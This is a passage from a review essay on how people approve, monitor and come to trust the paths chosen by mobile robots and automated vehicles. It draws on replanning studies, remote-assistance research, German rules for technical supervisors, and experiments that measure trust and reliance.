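The method would be hard to use in a warehouse because the simulation pauses while the model inspects a preview. In a real building, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 28 m during a 20-second review. The default tolerance of 10 mm is also too strict for driving. Saeed and colleagues' model car strayed much farther than that from its line in normal operation, so the limit would keep stopping it. If one "movement" were a drive down a 20 m aisle, a check at the end could miss a swerve in the middle. A mobile robot would need a wider tolerance and a continuous check, which amounts to keeping it within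 a corridor.

The robot would also need somewhere safe to stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that stopping an industrial robot midway can create risks, and recommends testing what happens when its authorization ends at random moments. A delivery robot that halts as soon as it leaves its approved corridor might block a fire door. When approving the path, the reviewer could also approve places for the robot to wait.

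### When to ask again

If the robot can't ask about every change, its software has to pick out the important ones. Shaikh and Goodrich propose a model for this in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning* (2019). The person chooses a path that balances the same three objectives as in the Adverb Palette, but the balance can change during the trip, for example when an enemy moves to where it can see the path.

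The model recalculates the cost of the whole path for each objective j:

Cⱼ* = cⱼ(1) + … + cⱼ(s) + cⱼ*(s+1) + … + cⱼ*(n)

Here s is how many of the n steps the robot has already taken, cⱼ(k) is the original cost of step k, and cⱼ*(k) is its cost after the change. The software rescales the totals into scores, as the palette does, and uses the cosine to compare their balance with the one the person chose.

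Suppose the person's preference matches route B, which scores 0.5 for time and 0.6 for avoiding the marked area. A queue at a door then adds 12 seconds, which lowers the time score to 0.1 on the original scale. The cosine between the preference and the route's scores drops from 1 to 0.86. If the designer has set the minimum cosine at 0.9, the robot stops and asks the person.

The cosine measures the balance between objectives, not how good the path is, so it can stay the same when a path gets worse on both. If route B becomes 5 seconds slower and the user extends the marked area so that the route crosses a third cell, the scores fall to 0.33 and 0.4, but the cosine is still 1 and nobody is asked about the change.

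Including the steps already taken also makes a warning less sensitive than one based only on the remaining steps. If the robot has covered 90% of an evenly exposed path and the rest becomes three times as exposed, the total exposure rises by only 20%.

Shaikh and Goodrich compared three triggers for a question:

- **Time:** the robot asks at regular intervals.
- **Mismatch:** it asks when the path no longer fits the balance the person chose.
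- **Detour:** it asks when the new path goes a different way around the obstacles, which puts it in another homotopy class.

At each trigger, the robot stops. The screen shows its position, the current path as a dashed line and the new path as a solid line. The person then chooses between "Stay with the current path" and "Switch to the new path".

Fifty people recruited online rated still images of such moments, three for each trigger. They said how satisfied they were that the robot had asked, and how likely they would be to recommend the new path. These are the averages on a scale from 1 (extremely satisfied or likely) to 5 (extremely dissatisfied or unlikely):

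| Trigger | Satisfaction with being asked | Recommending the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| Mismatch | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| Detour | 1.86 | 1.77 |

People rated the mismatch and detour triggers clearly better than the timer, with no significant difference between mismatch and detour. The paper gives 1.82 as the overall average for mismatch. Its own figures average 2.01, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

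Each trigger had only three images, so the choice of images could explain part of the result. One timer image scored 2.04 and 1.92, about as well as the mismatch images, presumably because the timer happened to go off at a useful moment. The participants also had no other work for the questions to interrupt. The study shows which questions people find reasonable, but it didn't test whether they would reject a bad new path or whether answering the questions makes the robot safer.

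The detour trigger would suit a planner that produces a new path every second. It would let nearly identical paths through and stop the robot when a new path switches aisles. It would miss a new path that stays in the same aisle but cuts through a soft region, so the software should also request approval whenever a new path breaks a rule that the approved one obeyed.

### Choosing paths for road vehicles

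Automated road vehicles raise the same problem at higher speed. In remote assistance, the vehicle does the driving, and an operator in a control room helps with decisions it can't make alone. For instance, the operator may have to let the vehicle cross a solid line to get past a parked lorry.

*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) presents a system in which the vehicle proposes the paths. When the vehicle gets stuck, its software temporarily opens areas normally off limits, such as bus lanes, parking areas and pavements. It sends the operator up to three paths, lists the exceptions each one needs and highlights the lowest-cost path. The operator picks one and takes responsibility for the legality of the exception. The vehicle remains responsible for safe driving, refines the path as it goes, and can stop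 and send a new request at any time.

The operator is therefore approving an exception more than an exact path, and the exception ends once the vehicle has passed the obstacle. This is safer than the approach in Wilde and colleagues' factory system, where one accepted shortcut can affect later trips.

However, the formula behind the highlighted path adds up a preference score for every exception on a stretch of road, and the software favors stretches with higher sums. It can therefore favor a stretch that needs two exceptions over an equally long one that needs only one of them, and may recommend the path that breaks more rules.

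*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing a path is easier than making one. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and new to remote operation, guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They chose from up to three offered paths, placed waypoints, or drew the path with a mouse.

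| Average result | Choosing a path | Placing waypoints | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the lane centre (choosing = 100) | 100 | 138 | 135 |
| Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |

Cars also waited least for attention when participants chose from offered paths, and most when participants drew the paths themselves. Participants missed the most requests when drawing, especially with four cars at once.

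Part of this advantage comes from the task design. At the default zoom, getting a car through took at least three choices, compared with seven waypoints or ten drawn lines. At least one offered path was always correct, so the study doesn't show whether operators would notice if every option were bad. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest offering paths by default, with waypoints as a fallback.

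Each choice also covered a path of at most 185 m, which takes less than 6 seconds at the cars' initial speed of about 120 km/h. An operator who approves such short paths has to return to the same car repeatedly.

In Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues' *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), experts rated choosing from offered paths above placing waypoints on every measure except controllability. But in most scenarios they preferred to correct what the vehicle perceives, for example by marking an area as drivable. The operator then approves a fact about the vehicle's surroundings, and the software plans the path.

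According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo robotaxi stopped near a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. Its software prompted a remote agent to say whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The car had been right to stop, and the agent's answer removed the reason for waiting. An agent who had to approve a path past the bus might have made the same mistake, but would at least have seen that the approval would let the car drive past.

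The software's own record was no better. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 times Waymo vehicles had illegally passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year.

An operator can also keep watching after giving approval. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who confirms the final trajectory and then monitors the vehicle as it drives. The operator could then notice if the vehicle left the approved path, but each moving vehicle would need its own operator.

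### How German law divides the decision

Germany has rules for this kind of approval in its Road Traffic Act. In 2021 it passed a law on driverless vehicles in defined operating areas (summarized in Library of Congress, 2021). The act's official text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to May 12, 2026.

Sections 1e and 1f set out what happens when a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law:

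1. The vehicle stops in the safest place possible and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes manoeuvres for continuing and sends the data a person needs to judge them.
3. The "technical supervisor" assesses the manoeuvre. They have to release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The vehicle has already stopped when the request arrives, so the supervisor doesn't have to decide within seconds. If the data are too poor to judge the situation, the supervisor has no duty to release the manoeuvre, and the vehicle can stay where it is. A warehouse could adopt both rules fairly easily.

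In some other kinds of failure, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. The vehicle has to check the instruction and reject it if it would endanger anyone. This protects against a careless supervisor, but only when the vehicle's sensors and software detect the danger. The vehicle must also stop safely if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor.

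The act does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle constantly. Sections 1d to 1f also do not define how closely the vehicle must follow the manoeuvre it proposed, so it is unclear whether a release covers an exact line or a corridor around it.

Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of releases, and data about unplanned lane changes and swerves. Investigators could use these records to compare what the supervisor released with what the vehicle did. Refusals aren't on the list, though they may be recorded among the commands sent to the vehicle, which the keeper must also store. Without a record of refusals, nobody can calculate how often supervisors say no.

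The supervisor must be a natural person, and the authorities may collect that person's name and qualifications. In February 2026 the industry association Bitkom asked the government to let a company fill the role, arguing in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that this would make it easier to divide the work and run larger fleets. The rules, as amended in May, still require a natural person.

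## Effects on trust

People's trust in a robot can change as they approve its paths and watch it drive. A supervisor who has seen the robot keep to its routes for weeks may start approving them without checking carefully, while one who has seen it stray may mark more of the map off-limits than necessary. Studies of previews and drawn regions often count higher trust as a benefit, but it is a benefit only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

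### Measuring trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), for example, has people answer 14 items from a common one, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, after every trial. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that this scale mainly measures judgements of performance, such as how often the robot was reliable. Another scale measures feelings, such as whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy.

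The choice of questionnaire items matters when evaluating previews because some items measure how well the robot communicates. In *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022), a system with an augmented-reality display and eye tracking scored higher than the baseline for being predictable, informative and communicative, and for providing feedback. A display that gives people more information will almost inevitably raise such scores, even if the robot drives no better.

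Researchers have to watch what people do to measure how much they rely on a robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) lists choices, such as delegating a task to the robot, and bodily signals, such as heart rate, which are hard to interpret. A more direct test is to let people put something at risk, such as a vase left near the robot's path. Someone who gives the robot the top rating but won't leave the vase there relies on it less than the rating suggests.

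Trust can be too low or too high. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) uses the term under-trust for cases where a robot is more capable than its user believes, which causes needless stress and work. Over-trust is more dangerous for a reviewer, who may stop checking the robot's paths. Trust also depends on more than capability. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which trust had a correlation of 0.60 with the robot's reliability and 0.45 with both its transparency and its warmth. A robot could gain trust by explaining itself well or seeming friendly, without becoming safer.

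### Fragile objects in a forbidden region

In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. They asked 30 people at a US college, 80% of them students, to protect breakable objects from a mobile robot by keeping them inside a forbidden region. The experiment used three ways of marking the region, each with a matching form of feedback:

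- **Cones:** the user put four plastic cones on the floor, and the robot drove around the room for about 12 seconds, avoiding the region.
- **Map:** the user clicked four points on a map, and the region turned red.
- **Augmented reality:** the user placed four virtual cones through a phone, and a virtual fence appeared on its screen.

Each participant used all three methods, one per task, with either the matching feedback or none. In one task, the researchers marked the region and participants placed a rickety table inside it with a fragile object on top. In another, participants spread two fragile and two durable objects over two tables, with one table near the region's edge and the other farther in. In the third, they marked their own region around a rickety table. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot would recognize the region, know to avoid it and actually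 avoid it.

The team interpreted a small region, or a short distance between the region's edge and the table, as a sign of trust, because either leaves the robot less margin for error.

| Method and feedback | Trust rating | Table to edge, researchers' region | Table to edge, own region | Area of own region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, none | 4.1 | 40 cm | 24 cm | 0.93 m² |
| Cones, robot's drive | 4.5 | 42 cm | 34 cm | 1.45 m² |
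| Map, none | 4.4 | 45 cm | 29 cm | 1.87 m² |
| Map, red shading | 4.1 | 34 cm | 35 cm | 1.96 m² |
| Augmented reality, none | 4.2 | 42 cm | 23 cm | 1.22 m² |
| Augmented reality, virtual fence | 4.3 | 22 cm | 20 cm | 1.08 m² |

The mismatch between ratings and behaviour was largest among people who saw the robot drive. They gave higher ratings, yet the regions they marked were 56% larger than those marked by people who used cones without feedback.

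Hudspeth and colleagues conclude that feedback tended to reduce trust as measured by behaviour, but their detailed results support this for only two of the three forms of feedback. With the robot's drive, one behavioural measure indicated more trust and six indicated less. With the shaded map, three indicated more and six less. With the virtual fence, five indicated more and two less.

The behavioural measures seem to reflect risk. People put fragile objects on the table near the edge in 16 of 60 placements, and durable ones in 29 of 60. But people can mark a large region for reasons other than distrust. Map users marked the largest regions, perhaps because they weren't sure where the table was on the map.

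Feedback may not have caused the 56% difference. People presumably saw the robot's drive only after marking their region, and the paper doesn't mention a chance to redraw it. If they couldn't redraw it, the drive came too late to affect the region's size. The task with the researchers' region avoids this problem. In that task, the table stood closer to the edge when people had the fence and the shaded map, but its position hardly changed when they saw the robot's drive. Most of the evidence that feedback lowered trust therefore comes from where people put the four objects.

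The samples were also small, with 15 people behind each average rating in the table and five behind each average distance and area. Comparing the four feedback conditions in pairs for each of the four objects gives 24 comparisons, so about one difference in distance from the table edge should be statistically significant by chance, and two were. The participants met the robot only once, in a staged lounge, and the fragile objects weren't their own.

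At the end, people marked a region again with whichever marking and feedback methods they liked. For marking, 60% chose augmented reality, 23% the map and 17% the cones. For feedback, 73% chose watching the robot drive, 23% the fence and 3% the shaded map. The most popular combination, chosen by 40%, was marking the region in augmented reality and then watching the robot drive.

Users have good reason to want feedback in a different form from their input. If a user clicks on a map and the same map turns red, this only confirms that the software stored the clicks. Driving the robot also tests its position estimate, costmap and controller, although only once.

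### Previews and large gains in rated trust

Some preview studies report much larger effects. In *XR-DT* (Wang, Byeon and colleagues, 2025), a headset showed people where a mobile robot planned to drive. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 2.20 without the display and 4.75 with it. Ratings of how well people could interpret the robot rose from 2.41 to 4.51, and safety ratings rose from 2.87 to 3.54.

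These figures come from 53 valid questionnaires out of 60. The paper doesn't report who the respondents were, which version they tried first, whether they wore a headset in both or how much their answers varied. If each person gave a single whole-number rating for trust, at least three quarters must have given the top mark. Such a high average could reflect enthusiasm for a new device as well as a considered judgement of the robot.

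The team's corridor trials are more informative about behaviour. When one pedestrian shared the corridor with the robot, the display increased the smallest distance between them from 0.64 to 0.75 m and cut the pedestrian's walking time from 11.4 to 10.7 seconds. People probably walked more confidently because they knew where the robot would go. There were no collisions with or without the display. The team didn't ask anyone to approve a path in these trials.

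*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) reports a better-controlled test, in which sixteen people handed a cube to a robot arm. The headset display showed where the robot's software had located the cube and how the arm would grip it. With the display, agreement with the statement "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time" rose from 3.06 to 3.94 out of 5. Participants wore the headset in every condition, so the headset itself can't explain the increase.

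In half of the conditions, the team shifted the robot's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 cm. People then had 10 failed handovers without the preview display and four with it, because they could see the error and move the cube to match. Without the added error, there were four failures either way. The increase in trust from the display didn't differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate estimates, though sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

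In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (September 2026) cite this handover study, among others, to support the claim that such displays are a well-established way to improve trust. Their own study didn't measure trust. Ten people used a headset to send a mobile robot between rooms and move objects with its arm. A display that added data to the real view scored 67.8 out of 100 for usability, compared with 36.0 for full virtual reality. When people could switch views freely, they spent 498 of the 600 seconds in the simplest augmented-reality view, which left out redundant data. Headset displays differ so much that a gain in trust from one may not carry over to another.

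### Whether choosing a path raises trust

People might trust a robot more simply because they had a say in what it does. When Hudspeth and colleagues let participants choose their own combination, the regions became smaller with all three methods, including a drop from 1.91 to 1.43 m² with the map. However, practice could explain this, because the free choice always came last, and so could the different feedback. The participants were also choosing an interface rather than a path.

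In *Do it my way!*, Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023) varied how much people could intervene while a simulated robot arm fed someone. The analysis covers 15 people, mostly software engineers. Trust averaged 2.37 out of 5 when they could only watch, 3.30 when they could stop the arm and 3.47 when they could also adjust its position. The same software controlled the arm each time, so being able to intervene raised trust without making the robot more capable.

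This is reasonable, because someone with a stop button has less to lose if the robot fails. The button accounts for 0.93 of the 1.10-point gain, so a visible stop control might raise a warehouse supervisor's trust more than a choice of four routes would. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) also found slightly higher trust when users had control, but it studied a coaching robot.

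In a fair test of whether choosing a route affects trust, one person would choose a route and another would be assigned the same one, so that both watch an identical drive. The test should also include some bad routes, because if people trust a route more when they picked it, they may watch the robot less closely when the route is dangerous.

### Trust after repeated use

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people who used a guide robot in a museum in three different weeks. When something blocked the way, users could press a button to make the robot ask for room or help, or deal with it themselves. Over time, they increasingly left the asking to the robot in noisy or crowded places but continued to handle it themselves in quiet ones. A single trust score would not have shown that their reliance on the robot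 grew more in some situations than in others.

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is closer to route approval because it studies logistics experts who were long-time users of an AI planning system. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, report that these experts' trust grew despite the system's mistakes. They learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

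Experience can also make people careless. Zhang's doctoral thesis on AI decision support found that people were especially likely to over-rely on recommendations when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions. Common types of explanation didn't solve the problem. A supervisor who approves nearly everything after six months may have learned when the planner is right or may have stopped checking, and a questionnaire could give the same score in both cases. Planted faults, which can measure acceptance of poor plans, would also distinguish the two cases.

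### When the robot leaves the approved path

A preview of a robot's path is somewhat like a promise. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot failed, promised to improve, and then failed again. Trust fell more than when the robot had not responded to its first failure. People may likewise be more disappointed by a robot that leaves the exact line they approved than by one that never showed them a path. Having them approve a corridor instead would avoid some of this disappointment.

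The reason for leaving the path also affects trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students follow a partner on virtual military missions. The partner was supposed to lead them around explosives. After an explosion a few metres ahead, it explained either that its sensor had missed the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because time was short.

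The students rated how much the partner cared about their welfare, on a scale from 1 to 5. After the explosion, the average was just over 3 in both cases. The sensor explanation brought it back to 3.8, where it had started, while the explanation about saving time lowered it further, to 2.7. Half of the students had a robot partner and half had a human character, and the results were similar.

A robot may break a supervisor's rule by crossing a soft region to save 15 seconds. Supervisors may resent this more than the same intrusion caused by a position error. It could help to list the broken rules before approval, because the supervisor would then knowingly accept the violation to save time.

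*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a robot's explanation for refusing to help affects trust, using a firefighting computer game with 38 players. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds, and average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.9 among players who learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate, and to 6.2 among those who read only "I'm busy". However, on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, trust fell by about 6 points in both groups, which makes the benefit of the explanation less certain.

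Webb and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Bai and Chen that more closely resembles a robot departing from its planned path. In a navigation task, a robot deviated from a person's instruction and then gave a reason. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. The most effective explanation may not be the true one, so a robot should say that a pallet blocked its way only if its sensor record shows a pallet.

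*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites research in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations. In an experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times, and their ratings fell less when the same failure recurred than when each failure was different. A robot that always swings wide at the same corner may therefore lose less trust than one that leaves its path in a different way each time.

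### Two ways to interpret a fall in trust

If people trust a robot less after seeing how it drives, they may stop using it or close off more floor than necessary, which lengthens its trips. But the drop in trust may also correct an expectation that was too high. Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that trust fell in their study because people expected more of the robot than it could do, and lowered their expectations without realizing it once they saw it in action.

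Whether the virtual fence made people overconfident depends on how far the robot strays, which the experiment didn't report. The errors used earlier for safety margins, 10 cm in position and 14 cm in steering, could carry a robot up to 24 cm past a boundary. In the researchers' region, people who saw the virtual fence put the table 22 cm from the edge, which is within that range, so the fence would have made them overconfident. People who watched the robot drive left 42 cm, which would have been safe. If the robot never strayed more than 5 cm, both distances would have been safe and the larger one would only have wasted space.

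The fence was a weak reason to move the table closer because it showed where the region was but not how well the robot would keep out of it.

An experiment could separate the two interpretations by using one robot that respects the boundary and another that cuts 20 cm inside it. Useful feedback should lead people to move the table closer to the edge with the first robot and farther from it with the second. A study with only the first robot can't separate the interpretations, because a display that raised trust in every robot would produce the same result.

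Until someone runs such a test, a site shouldn't drop a form of feedback just because it makes people more cautious. Supervisors can spot excess caution on the map as large regions and long detours, and correct it, while excess trust may stay hidden until the robot hits something. The site can compare the margins people leave with how far its robots actually stray, but it has to measure the straying with a tape measure or an external camera, because the robot's own log contains the same position errors.
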